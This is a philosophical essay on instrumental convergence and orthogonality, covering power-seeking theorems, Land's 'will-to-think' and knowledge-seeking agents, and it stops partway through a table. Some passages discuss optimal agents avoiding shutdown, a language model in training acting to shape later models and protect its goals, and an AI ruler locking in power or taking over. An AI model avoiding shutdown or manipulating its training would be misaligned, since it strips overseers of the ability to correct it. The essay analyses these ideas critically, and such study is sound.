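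*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This seems right about a robot that loses interest in chess overnight, but less convincing about a robot deciding today whether to press a button that will end its interest tomorrow. The robot still wants chess while it decides, and pressing the button would lead to less chess.

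### Two doors

Suppose a visitor to a house has to choose between two doors that lock behind her. One leads to a bedroom. The other leads to a hall, from which she can go on to a kitchen, a library or a garden. We know nothing about what she wants, so we draw her utilities for the bedroom, kitchen, library and garden independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each is then equally likely to be her favourite, so the hall leads to her favourite three times in four. The bedroom is worth 0.5 to her on average, and the best of the other three places is worth 0.75. She will usually choose the hall, even though she doesn't want options for their own sake.

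Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general results of this kind. Their agent moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it plans perfectly, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the factor by which a reward is scaled down for each step it is delayed. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front converts the total to a per-step figure. If each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3.

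Turner and colleagues then ask what is best for "most" reward functions. They take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle it in every possible way. In the house, four different utilities can be shuffled in 24 ways, and 18 of them put the highest utility beyond the hall. In their main theorems, they prove, roughly, that if the options in one region include a copy of the options in another, at least as many shuffles make the larger region best as make the smaller one best. Since shutdown leaves an agent with a single option, they conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid it.

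In one of their examples, an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. They proved that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half the shuffles of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this minimum to three quarters, the same proportion as in the house. It adds that in the video game Pac-Man, which has thousands of possible futures, dying immediately is best for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

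### The spread of goals

These proportions depend on how likely we assume each goal to be. Suppose visitors usually arrive tired, so we draw their utility for the bedroom from between 0 and 2 and leave the other utilities as they were. Half the time, the bedroom is worth more than 1, which is more than any other option can be worth. The rest of the time, it is the favourite in one case out of four. A visitor therefore chooses the bedroom 62.5% of the time, although the hall still has three times as many options.

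The proportions also depend on how we count outcomes. If the bedroom has 97 beds, and we draw a separate utility for each, the visitor's favourite place will be a bed 97% of the time. If she doesn't care which bed she sleeps in, the figure drops back to 25%. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a similar case against Turner and colleagues. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which an agent can do only harmless things like counting sheep. The theorems then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland and never leaving. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, we are no longer just counting states, because our reply assumes something about what the agent wants.

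Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. He gives helping an old lady across the road a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Half the shuffles of those two values favour robbery. If we add blackmail and murder as options, three quarters of the shuffles favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. His values weren't assigned at random, and a well-trained machine's wouldn't be either. The objection seems right, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it when they say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their theorems apply best to an agent whose goals we know nothing about.

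### Is it worth seeking power?

Even if power would be useful to most agents, they may not seek it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. A machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by stopping to gather resources. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that we first need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and questions whether the usual accounts support a dangerous kind of convergence.

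Gallow imagines an ideally rational agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. He assumes that her desire for each outcome has the same expected strength, is equally likely to exceed or fall short of that strength by any given amount, and is independent of her desires for other outcomes. Under these assumptions, in a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either.

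This is consistent with the case of the two doors, because the visitor who enters the hall chooses where to go next. If a servant took her to the kitchen, library or garden at random, the hall would be worth the average of the three to her, not the highest, and she would choose it only half the time. She favours the hall because she can choose later, not because of the number of places she might end up.

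When Sia chooses among three or more acts, Gallow finds a mild preference for those that leave less to chance. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A certain outcome scores 1, and an even three-way lottery scores 0.58. Suppose Sia can choose between one certain outcome and two such lotteries, and we draw her desires for the seven different outcomes from a bell curve. She will choose the certain outcome 38% of the time and each lottery 31% of the time. Averaging brings the lotteries' values closer to the middle, so the certain outcome is more often her favourite and also more often the option she likes least.

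Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her desires unchanged and towards acts that allow her more choices later, but not towards survival, resources or self-improvement as such. He explains in an online discussion that a "bias" towards an act means only that Sia is more likely to choose it than if she picked at random. If she has ten options, she could be biased towards one and still be unlikely to choose it.

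*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives somewhat more support to the idea of convergence. Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will almost certainly choose it.

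An agent that learns something without giving anything up can still act as it would have acted in ignorance, so learning never reduces its range of lotteries. Almost any agent that wants anything therefore has a reason to learn in such cases, as the football manager had a reason to open the sealed envelope. We can thus derive an instrumental drive to think from nearly any goal. But this drive can't explain where the goal came from, and it may disappear when the agent has to give something up to learn.

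In other cases it isn't clear which position gives an agent more power. Suppose two travel companies each offer a mystery trip to one of four cities. Veto Tours lets the customer rule out one city and picks among the other three with equal probability. Boost Tours lets her raise the chance of one city to 1/2 and gives each of the others a chance of 1/6.

| Customer | Veto Tours | Boost Tours |
|---|---|---|
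| Loves three cities (1 each), hates the fourth (0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Loves one city (1), hates the other three (0) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The customer who is easy to please chooses Veto Tours, and the one who is hard to please chooses Boost Tours. Tarsney uses a case with this structure to prove that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. To predict their choices, we first need to know what sort of preferences these agents tend to have.

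He thinks convergence is a better guide to agents that could gain the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, since almost every agent would find that ability useful. It is a weaker guide to agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up a quiet life. He also points out that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends all want mushrooms and green peppers on their pizza, and each would give way to anyone who asked for something else, then each of them has complete power over the pizza.

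### Means that an end requires

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains instrumental goals using Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Something is hypothetically necessary if an end cannot be achieved without it, as a saw must be made of something hard if it is going to cut. Fourie argues that instrumental goals are necessary for AI systems in the same way, given the ends that people impose on them over long periods and in particular surroundings. Other behaviour may only look like the pursuit of an instrumental goal, and arise by accident when training, users and equipment interact in unintended ways.

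Fourie relies on Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of its own nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people made it for that purpose. But hypothetical necessity works the same way for both. An oak needs water if it is to grow, and a bed needs a frame if it is to hold a sleeper. In both cases the end explains the means, but we can't infer a single end from the means, since a hard blade is equally useful for building a gallows and cutting one down.

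If most intelligent agents seek knowledge and resources as means, many of them might still come to value both for their own sake, as Mill's miser came to value money. But that would require a further process like Mill's association, which not every agent need have. If Omohundro is right, the chess robot would have a reason to prevent such a change in its goals.

### Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis

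Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but not to make all agents' values the same. She rejects both the "diagonal" view, that all agents move towards the same final goals as they become more intelligent, and the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence makes no difference to which final goals an agent can easily have. She guesses that the truth lies about three degrees from the diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what the number measures.

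### Becoming more coherent

One of Taylor's arguments concerns coherence. In a complicated world, no real agent can do all the calculations needed to maximise expected utility, so a simple agent will have rough and partly inconsistent preferences. Inconsistent preferences can waste an agent's time and energy. In an example of Omohundro's, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis might drive round in circles without ever being better off by their own standards. More intelligent agents should notice such problems and remove them, so Taylor concludes that values aren't independent of intelligence.

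This does give a reason to expect some change. Tarsney doubts that such pressures must turn every capable agent into an expected utility maximiser, but an agent that notices it is driving in circles will probably do something about it. However, the driver can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences:

- Reversing Chicago over Memphis leaves Memphis as the favourite.
- Reversing Memphis over New York leaves New York as the favourite.
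- Reversing New York over Chicago leaves Chicago as the favourite.

Each repair produces a consistent ranking, so the demand for consistency doesn't determine which one the driver adopts. If the driver barely minds whether they are in New York or Chicago, they will probably give up that preference, but then the strength of their existing desires determines the choice. Three equally intelligent drivers could end up in three different cities. This fits Taylor's thesis well and doesn't support the diagonal view.

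### When a concept breaks down

Taylor also argues that people state their goals in terms of what they think exists, and that learning can change those beliefs. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls the resulting problem an "ontological crisis". Totschnig's instruction to collect phlogiston would cause one when the agent learned that phlogiston doesn't exist.

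Learning more about the world often causes no crisis for an agent's goals. Someone who wants a glass of water and learns that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen still knows what she wants. Taylor thinks a new theory causes no difficulty if it agrees with the old one and just adds detail, but that advances in physics haven't been like that. Suppose two sisters, one on Earth and one on Mars, want to light candles at the same moment on their mother's birthday. Then they learn from Einstein that whether two distant events happen at the same moment depends on how the observer is moving. They now have to decide whose clock to use, and their original wish doesn't settle it, though in practice the difference would be a fraction of a second.

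De Blanc's solution is to translate. For each state s′ in the new theory, the agent works out how closely it corresponds to each state s in the old one, choosing the translation that best preserves what its actions do. We can write the new utility function as

U<sub>new</sub>(s′) = Σ M(s | s′) × U<sub>old</sub>(s),

where M(s | s′) is how much of s′ the translation assigns to s. Taylor objects that there are many ways to measure how well a translation preserves things, and that choosing between them seems to be more a matter of preference than of rationality. If she is right, agents with the same goal and the same new physics might come to want slightly different things.

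But a new theory doesn't make opposite goals converge. If we replace U<sub>old</sub> with −U<sub>old</sub> and translate it in the same way, we get −U<sub>new</sub>. A brother who wanted to spoil the birthday by having the candles lit at different moments would face the same choice of clock as his sisters and would still want the opposite of what they want.

An exception is a goal whose central concept corresponds to nothing in the new theory. Someone who wants to collect phlogiston and someone who wants to destroy it may both lose their goal when they learn that it doesn't exist. Learning can also make new goals possible. Taylor points out that animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. The range of goals an agent can have may well grow with its intelligence.

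### Reasoning about what nobody can prove

Taylor's most technical argument comes from logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market. A growing number of computer programs bet on whether statements are true, a theorem prover settles the bets as it finds proofs, and the market prices serve as probabilities. Prices approach 1 for provable statements and 0 for refutable ones.

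The theory can neither prove nor refute some statements, which are called undecidable. The market never settles bets on these statements, and their long-run prices can differ depending on how the method is set up. In that respect they are like final goals, about which reasoning agents may never agree. But their prices also change as trading continues, because traders can profit when prices are inconsistent. Taylor infers that this model of a reasoner doesn't divide into beliefs that converge and values that stay fixed. If we add a symbol for utility to the language, the prices of statements about utility will change too.

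Some of these changes are ordinary learning. Suppose an agent wants to choose whichever of two enormous numbers has more prime factors. Its estimates may change many times as it calculates, but its goal stays the same. Taylor's argument is stronger when a judgement about utility depends on something undecidable. No proof can then show the agent that its earlier estimate was wrong, so the change looks more like a change of goal than a discovery about what its goal requires.

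A defender of orthogonality can reply that we could keep a fixed utility function outside the market and use the market only to estimate how well each plan would satisfy it. Taylor answers that this simple division tends to fail in powerful systems. A system that searches through enough programs may come across one with aims of its own, which then takes over. That may make an agent with a fixed utility function hard to build, but it doesn't show that one is impossible. Logical induction also requires far more computing power than any real agent has, so it is only indirect evidence about real minds.

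### Which agents are possible and which are likely

Defenders of orthogonality can accept much of this, because their thesis concerns which agents are possible, not which are likely. *Instrumental Convergence*, published by If Anyone Builds It as an online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, states the thesis as a claim about what a superintelligent machine could "in principle" pursue. It adds that, in practice, current methods could produce machines with a huge variety of final goals that researchers can't easily predict. Instrumental goals are easier to predict because many different final goals require the same ones, just as drivers with different destinations nearly all have to stop for fuel.

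The answer defends the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. Taylor herself rejects the diagonal view partly because an agent that wants only paperclips seems possible. She mainly objects to the strong form, and she thinks forecasters should care more about which combinations of intelligence and goals are natural than about which are possible.

We can't predict what agents will be like just from knowing which goals are possible. Even if agents' values tended to change as they became more intelligent, we couldn't infer from this where those values would end up, as the three drivers show. To find out which goals are likely, we have to look at how particular agents get them.

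### Goals in trained machines

Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, the agent collected the keys and ignored the chests. It was still competent, but it now pursued what had been a means to the intended goal. The agent was very simple, and Thorstad doubts that a language model would make the same mistake. He told an older model, GPT-4o, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone alive tumours to speed up research. It refused, citing unnecessary harm. This is some evidence that the model had absorbed more than the literal instruction, but a model's answer about an imagined case may not match its behaviour in a real one.

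Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in language models more systematically. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then calculated the utilities that best accounted for the choices. Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the preferences among three outcomes were circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

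We would expect this from Taylor's argument about coherence. The more capable models also had more similar utilities. This could be evidence for the diagonal view, but as Mazeika and colleagues note, these models learn from much the same human writing, so they may have learned similar preferences from it. We would need to compare equally capable models trained on very different material to tell whether intelligence played any part. The researchers also retrained a model to have preferences closer to those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They changed its preferences without making it larger, which fits the orthogonality thesis better.

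All such results call for care, because Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the preferences models express in surveys can shift with minor changes in how the questions are presented. A model may therefore be coherent within one format without having preferences that would guide it in another. Even stable preferences needn't be final. A person who always prefers £20 to £10 has coherent preferences about money, but may want it only for what it will buy.

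A language model might also show something like Omohundro's goal preservation. For example, a model in training might begin, unprompted, to reason about how its actions would shape later models, and act to protect the goals it believed its developers wanted.

A model might try to influence its training for the sake of a goal it drew from its beliefs about what its developers wanted. This behaviour would show only how a model acts on a goal it already has. A model with different beliefs about what its developers wanted could use the same reasoning to protect the opposite goal.

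## Is there a will to think that overrides every other value?

The British philosopher Nick Land doubts that a very intelligent mind would keep protecting whatever goal it started with. In essays on his blog Xenosystems in the 2010s, he argued that such a mind would come to want greater intelligence more than anything else, a desire he calls the "will-to-think".

### Land's position

Most of the argument comes from four essays, "Against Orthogonality", "Stupid Monsters", "More Thought" and "Will-to-Think". In plain terms, it goes like this:

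1. Nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating instrumental ones.
2. An advanced intelligence works on itself, so it examines its values instead of simply serving them.
3. Nobody can think about whether to put thinking first without having already decided to.
4. Minds that put intelligence first will defeat minds that hold it back for the sake of something else.
5. So as minds become more intelligent, they will come to want intelligence above everything, and nobody can give a good reason for wanting otherwise.

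The premises don't build on one another. The claim about nature supports a developmental derivation, the claim about self-examination a constitutive one, the claim about deliberation a justificatory one, and the claim about competition a selective one.

Jessica Taylor rejects Land's conclusion, which she calls the "diagonality thesis", though she finds no exact statement of it in his essays. Land doesn't expect minds to converge on kindness or justice. One of Taylor's objections is that the standard mathematical accounts of an ideal agent leave open both its utility function and its beliefs about things it can never test.

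Some of Land's readers defend the thesis by comparing a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human being, a series in which curiosity seems to grow with intelligence. But human beings also want jewellery, revenge and football trophies, which rats don't. The comparison is at least as good evidence that intelligence increases the number of things a creature can want.

### Overgrown means

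Land writes that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Hypertrophy is overgrowth, so he is claiming that evolution produces final values roughly as Mill's miser came to love money. Pollack (2017), in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, finds this plausible, since love, loyalty and a sense of justice may have evolved because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes.

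Land says that Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He thinks it is hopeless to look for any higher purpose outside nature. Pollack calls this a statement of faith, because Land can't know that there is nothing outside nature to find.

People who don't believe in anything outside nature can also reject Land's claim that only Omohundro's drives are real. Suppose a mother's love began as a way of passing on genes but has become a final value, and she will now give up her money and safety for her child. Nature has then produced a real purpose that isn't one of those drives, so Land's account of where final values come from counts against his claim.

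Something can be useful for nearly every goal without overriding those goals. Land could reply that intelligence is special because it helps with nearly everything, but money does too, and most people who have it still spend it on other things they value. Pollack adds that if nature is all there is, he is free to choose his own goals, such as loving his neighbour.

### A mind that works on itself

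In "Stupid Monsters", Land considers whether a superintelligent machine could devote itself to paperclips. He finds the idea laughable because he thinks an advanced intelligence's thinking is always "an action upon itself". Such a mind changes how it thinks, so it will also examine what it is thinking for. "More Thought" compares this to the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation and adds that a slave can't be a full intelligence.

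Land's main evidence is human history. Our brains evolved because they helped to spread genes, yet people use contraception, and they also broke the commandments Moses gave them. Land suggests that large brains are rare in the history of life because it is so hard to keep one working for a purpose other than its own.

There are simpler explanations for that rarity. Brains use a lot of energy, and an animal that can't learn much from others may gain little by being slightly cleverer. Contraception shows that thinking creatures can stop serving the process that shaped them, but people use it for the sake of their careers, their sleep or the children they already have, and few use the time saved to make themselves more intelligent.

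Taylor suggests a version of the argument that is easier to believe. In it, a mind has several parts, one of which scores possible futures by a simple rule. If the other parts become much cleverer and this one doesn't, they may develop aims of their own and work around it, as ministers might work around a child king. The mind would then pursue their aims instead, and we couldn't tell what those were just from knowing that the parts were clever.

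Land is more convincing when he says that a mind has to want to think in order to think at all. A mind does need some motive strong enough to make it think, but that motive can be a desire for something else. An accountant, for example, can think hard all day because she wants her salary.

### Gandhi and the pill

Discussions of whether agents preserve their goals often use a story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he refuses it because he doesn't want people to die. Land thinks this case is too easy, because Gandhi knows in advance what the pill will do. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might radically change his values, and only someone who had taken it could think the changes through. Land calls the desire to take this pill the will to think. Gandhi could refuse it only if he trusted something more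 than intelligence as a guide to doing right, which Land calls "self-destructively contradictory".

By Gandhi's present values, the right choice depends on the odds. Suppose he can expect to settle 10 conflicts peacefully without the pill. With it, he would settle 30 if his values survived and none if they didn't. If p is the probability that they survive, he should take the pill when

30p > 10,

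so p must be more than one third. If a changed Gandhi would instead use his new intelligence to start 50 conflicts, the condition becomes

30p − 50(1 − p) > 10,

and p must be more than three quarters. A Gandhi who cares only about peace will therefore take the pill if p is 0.9, even though he has no will to think. If p is 0.5 and he fears the worse outcome, he will refuse it, but he needn't doubt the power of intelligence. A man on trial may think that a certain barrister is the cleverest in the country, and for that very reason hope that she isn't prosecuting him.

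Land could answer that Gandhi shouldn't judge the changes by his present values, because a more intelligent Gandhi might see that those values were mistaken. People do sometimes change their values this way and consider it progress. If the pill would make Gandhi drop a value only when he had found something wrong with it, he has a reason to welcome the change. But brain injuries also change people's values, without their finding anything wrong with the old ones, and Gandhi can't tell which sort of change the pill would bring. If he trusts his new values just because they would come from a more intelligent person, he assumes that greater intelligence never comes with worse values, which is part of what Land is trying to prove.

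Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also writes about philosophy, objects that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to subvert his values. He could first work out what it means to preserve or subvert a value. Or he could study which ways of thinking tend to reach the right answers in philosophy before applying any of them to his values. This objection is serious because Land presents the choice as a strict yes or no, and the story is persuasive largely because it offers no option between blind trust and refusal.

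Taylor replies that the pill isn't very realistic, but that thinking hard about such questions will in practice change Gandhi's values too. She also points out that values often don't apply to unfamiliar things until someone has thought about them. A rabbit has no preference about how to arrange the stars, and Gandhi may have none about whether people can do violence to a machine.

Dai answers that thinking doesn't always change a person's values. Some people study the foundations of ethics, conclude that there are no moral truths to discover, and decide to keep the values they have, though he thinks they are overconfident. Unlike with the pill, Gandhi can also stop partway through ordinary thinking and check how it is changing him.

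### Can anyone reject the will to think for a reason?

Land's most ambitious argument would end the debate as soon as it began. "We cannot, of course, agree to think about it without already deciding," he writes of the will to think. The reasoning seems to be:

1. To decide for good reasons whether thought comes first, a person has to think about it.
2. Anyone who does this is letting thought settle the matter.
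3. Anyone who lets thought settle the matter is putting thought above everything else.
4. So nobody can reject the will to think for good reasons without self-contradiction.

Step 3 is false. A woman lying awake at night has to think to decide whether to stop thinking and go to sleep, but she can conclude without contradiction that she should stop. Land might say that she is only resting so that she can think better tomorrow. That reply doesn't fit an old mathematician with a month to live who can either finish a proof or spend the time with his grandchildren, and who chooses his grandchildren after careful thought. He has used thought to compare two things he values, but he needn't value thought more than either of them, just as a shopper who weighs two melons needn't value the scales more than the melons.

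"Putting thought first" can mean accepting whatever careful thinking concludes, or it can mean wanting as much intelligence as possible. These can conflict. If a mathematician concludes after careful thought that his grandchildren matter more than a proof he is working on, he can accept that conclusion only by giving up the proof. Anyone who puts thought first in the first sense therefore has to allow that careful thinking might lead them to reject the will to think as their highest value.

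Land is right that people who refuse to think at all can't give reasons for refusing. But most people who value something above intelligence are willing to think about it.

He also argues that a superior mind would be better at solving any problem we have. He calls this mind Pythia, after the priestess who gave prophecies at Delphi. "Whatever we want (consistently) leads through Pythia," he writes, and so "what we really want, is Pythia". The same reasoning would imply that drivers really want to go to the petrol station, when they stop there only for the fuel to get somewhere else.

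### Will the minds that love thinking win?

If some people won't reason about the matter, Land thinks the only question left is who will win. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, makes a fuller case that lovers of intelligence will win. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker could exist and that intelligence doesn't make anyone kind. But it argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals "natively route through intelligence" have a systematic advantage, so the others are unlikely to last.

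The title is a little misleading, since the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, as Yudkowsky defines it, does not predict who would win a competition. But some readers take the thesis as a prediction. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* notes that Stuart Armstrong first defends the possibility of highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal, and then says that high intelligence puts very little constraint on goals. Readers can easily take this to mean that all goals are about equally likely. In an informal online poll, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals.

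According to lumpenspace, a "dumb" goal burdens an agent in a competition. A paperclip-maker has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and go on wanting paperclips after learning that it wants them only because of an accident in its training. The last requirement need not be much of a burden, since parents can learn why parental love evolved and still love their children. The others might be a greater burden, and the effect depends on how that burden grows.

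Suppose two trading houses each start with £100, and money grows by 10% a year. One house's owners love learning for its own sake. The other's owners want to build an enormous statue of their founder one day, and keeping this ambition alive costs them something.

| Cost of the ambition | Wealth after 100 years, compared with the rival | Wealth after 500 years, compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|
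| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| £1 a year | 90% | 90% |
| 2 percentage points of growth | 16% | 0.01% |

If the cost is fixed, the statue-builders fall slightly behind and then stay level, because £1 soon becomes trivial to them. They dwindle to almost nothing only if the cost rises in proportion to their wealth. As a paperclip-maker grows, it might have to check more copies of itself, but it wouldn't need a longer definition of a paperclip.

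Valuing intelligence for its own sake has disadvantages too. The house that loves learning might fund research into Etruscan grammar while its rival buys ships. An agent that wants to be more intelligent also has to keep its goal intact as its theories change, and "intelligence" may be harder to define than "paperclip".

### Valuing intelligence only as a means

The statue-builders could put off building the statue until they are secure. Until then, they would study the same things and make the same investments as a sensible house that loves learning. In the essay, lumpenspace concedes that a paperclip-maker could do science and hoard computing power "for now", but thinks this doesn't settle which agents will survive, because an agent's motives also have to hold up when it reflects on them or meets something nobody foresaw.

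An agent that loves discovery may find useful things that a more calculating agent would never have looked for. But a calculating agent that knows this can fund research with no obvious use and copy its rivals' discoveries.

Taylor thinks that a machine that wanted paperclips and a machine that wanted a good future for people would agree about most things for perhaps the next million years. Both would turn much of the Earth into computers, gather more of the sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. They would disagree about what to make with these resources afterwards. Competition can favour one agent over another only if they differ in what they do or can do. If Taylor is right, competition might do little for a very long time to determine which final goals survive.

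### Lock-in by one winner

The strongest objection, according to lumpenspace, is that an agent with a stupid goal has to win only once. If it defeated all its rivals early, it could prevent new ones from arising and make paperclips unopposed. In the essay, lumpenspace replies that ruling everything would be hard work, because the ruler would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully foresee. In a discussion of the essay, lumpenspace compares such a ruler to Rome and the British Empire, arguing that if it stopped learning, it would fall apart and the pieces would start competing again.

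But those empires had neighbours and subjects with plans of their own, and a ruler of everything might have neither. Ruling also gives the ruler a reason to stay intelligent, which isn't the same as wanting intelligence for its own sake. To lumpenspace's credit, the essay lists results that would count against its view. One would be a narrow goal locking in early. Another would be increasingly capable models keeping to the literal targets of their training even when their picture of the world changes greatly.

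### What spreads and what an agent wants

Competition may not favour intelligence. One critic of the essay points out that ants are very successful, and imagines simple agents that copy themselves using almost no resources, steal each other's useful tricks and overwhelm cleverer agents by their numbers. Thinking also uses energy. If the energy supply is fixed, the agents that spread best may be only just intelligent enough to find energy and copy themselves.

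*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* replies that ants aren't competing with humans to control the future, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt. Taylor adds that a large fleet of simple probes won't help a side with a bad military strategy. These replies are fair, but they make a mixture of clever and simple agents look more likely than a world in which every agent loves thinking.

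Agents of some kind can spread without wanting whatever makes them spread. The Shakers, a celibate Christian group, have almost died out, while the Amish, who have large families, have multiplied. Amish parents may want children and want to obey God without wanting there to be more Amish. Similarly, if agents that learn a great deal replace all the others, we still won't know what they are learning for.

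### Accepting the prediction and fearing it

Some people find Land's prediction convincing and dread it. They argue that agents that put everything into gaining power will outcompete those that don't, until no other value is left. They think this could happen even inside a single ruler, if its parts competed. Pythia would then kill everyone, use up the Earth and move on to the sun.

They don't think this is inevitable. A ruler with good values might last indefinitely if it kept checking whether those values had changed and restored an earlier copy of itself when they had. They hope someone will build such a ruler before Pythia arrives. They largely agree with Land about which minds tend to win, but draw the opposite conclusion about what to do.

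Their version of the prediction is also about power more than thought. If the struggle favours whoever is best at gaining power, the survivors will think only as much as they need to for that purpose. A dictator, for example, may close the universities because they threaten his hold on the country.

### Is winning a reason?

According to Le's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), the Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani wrote his first book under Land's influence but later moved away from Land and developed a philosophy of mind that draws on Hegel and the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. He still believes in something like a drive to think. In an essay for the art journal e-flux, he describes thought as striving to elaborate its own ends.

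In *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), published by Triple Ampersand, Negarestani accuses Land of treating selection as a judge, so that whatever survives deserves to survive. On that view, objections count only as symptoms of fear and need no answer. Negarestani replies that winning is different from being right. A chess player might win by moving a piece while her opponent is out of the room, but that wouldn't show that her position had been good. Hunting and being hunted probably helped our ancestors become good at deceiving and predicting, but it doesn't follow that we should judge reasoning by whether it defeats someone.

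He also discusses Jack London's novel *The Sea-Wolf*. Wolf Larsen, a brutal and well-read sea captain, lectures people about survival while he torments them. His brother, Death Larsen, can hardly read or write, but succeeds through bribery, sabotage and cruelty. If Death Larsen can win without a philosophy, Land shouldn't be so confident that the winners will be those who love thinking.

Negarestani also argues that people help make the environments in which selection happens. For example, a newspaper that pays its writers by the click will soon have a different staff from one that fines them for mistakes. So who wins depends partly on people's decisions about what to reward, and they can argue about those decisions.

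A prediction that Pythia will win doesn't give anyone a reason to want Pythia. Land could say that he is only predicting, but to give a reason he would have to rely on his claim that nobody can consistently refuse. For Negarestani, reasoning means making claims that other people can criticise, and revising them when the criticism is good. Reasoning in this sense could lead people to revise almost any goal, including the goal of becoming more intelligent. Gandhi could explain in public why he won't take the pill, listen carefully to Land's objections and still refuse, and he might be reasoning better than someone who swallowed it at once.

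## What does an artificial agent do when its only drive is to learn?

Land's prediction is about minds that nobody has built, but researchers have built simple agents whose only objective is to learn or explore, and have worked out how ideal versions would behave. If a drive to think could by itself produce goals as varied as people's, we might hope to see the beginnings of this in such agents. They are also better evidence than people in one way, because we can find out what their designers gave them besides this objective.

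### An ideal knowledge-seeker

Artificial agents that learn by trial and error usually work for a reward, a number attached to results the designers want, such as points in a video game. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described a mathematical ideal of such an agent, called AIXI. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau objected that AIXI isn't fully autonomous and proposed an agent that needs no teacher, because it aims only to explore its world as well as possible. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed a version for worlds that involve chance.

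This agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions, and gives each one a probability. In the case that most interested Orseau and his colleagues, the list covers every world that a computer program could simulate, and simpler worlds start with higher probabilities. The agent updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule after each observation. We can measure its uncertainty as

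H = −Σ w(h) × log₂ w(h),

where w(h) is the probability it gives to hypothesis h. The information gain from an observation is H before the observation minus H after it. The unit is the bit, which is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The agent plans ahead and chooses the actions from which it expects to gain the most information.

Orseau and colleagues proved that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. They also showed that it doesn't mistake noise for information and avoids actions that lead to traps it could never escape. No computer could run the ideal agent exactly. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that if the agent plans only a finite distance ahead, a computer can approximate its behaviour more and more closely, though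 we would never know how close the approximation was.

### Surprise and learning

Wanting to learn is different from wanting to be surprised, though the two are easy to confuse. The surprise of an observation, in bits, is −log₂ of its probability, so each toss of a coin we know is fair carries one bit of surprise. The toss teaches us nothing about the coin, so the information gain is zero. A test that decides between two equally likely hypotheses also carries one bit of surprise, but it gives us one bit of information. In general, the expected surprise of an observation is the expected information gain plus noise, which is the unpredictability that would remain even if we knew which hypothesis was true.

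| Observation | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
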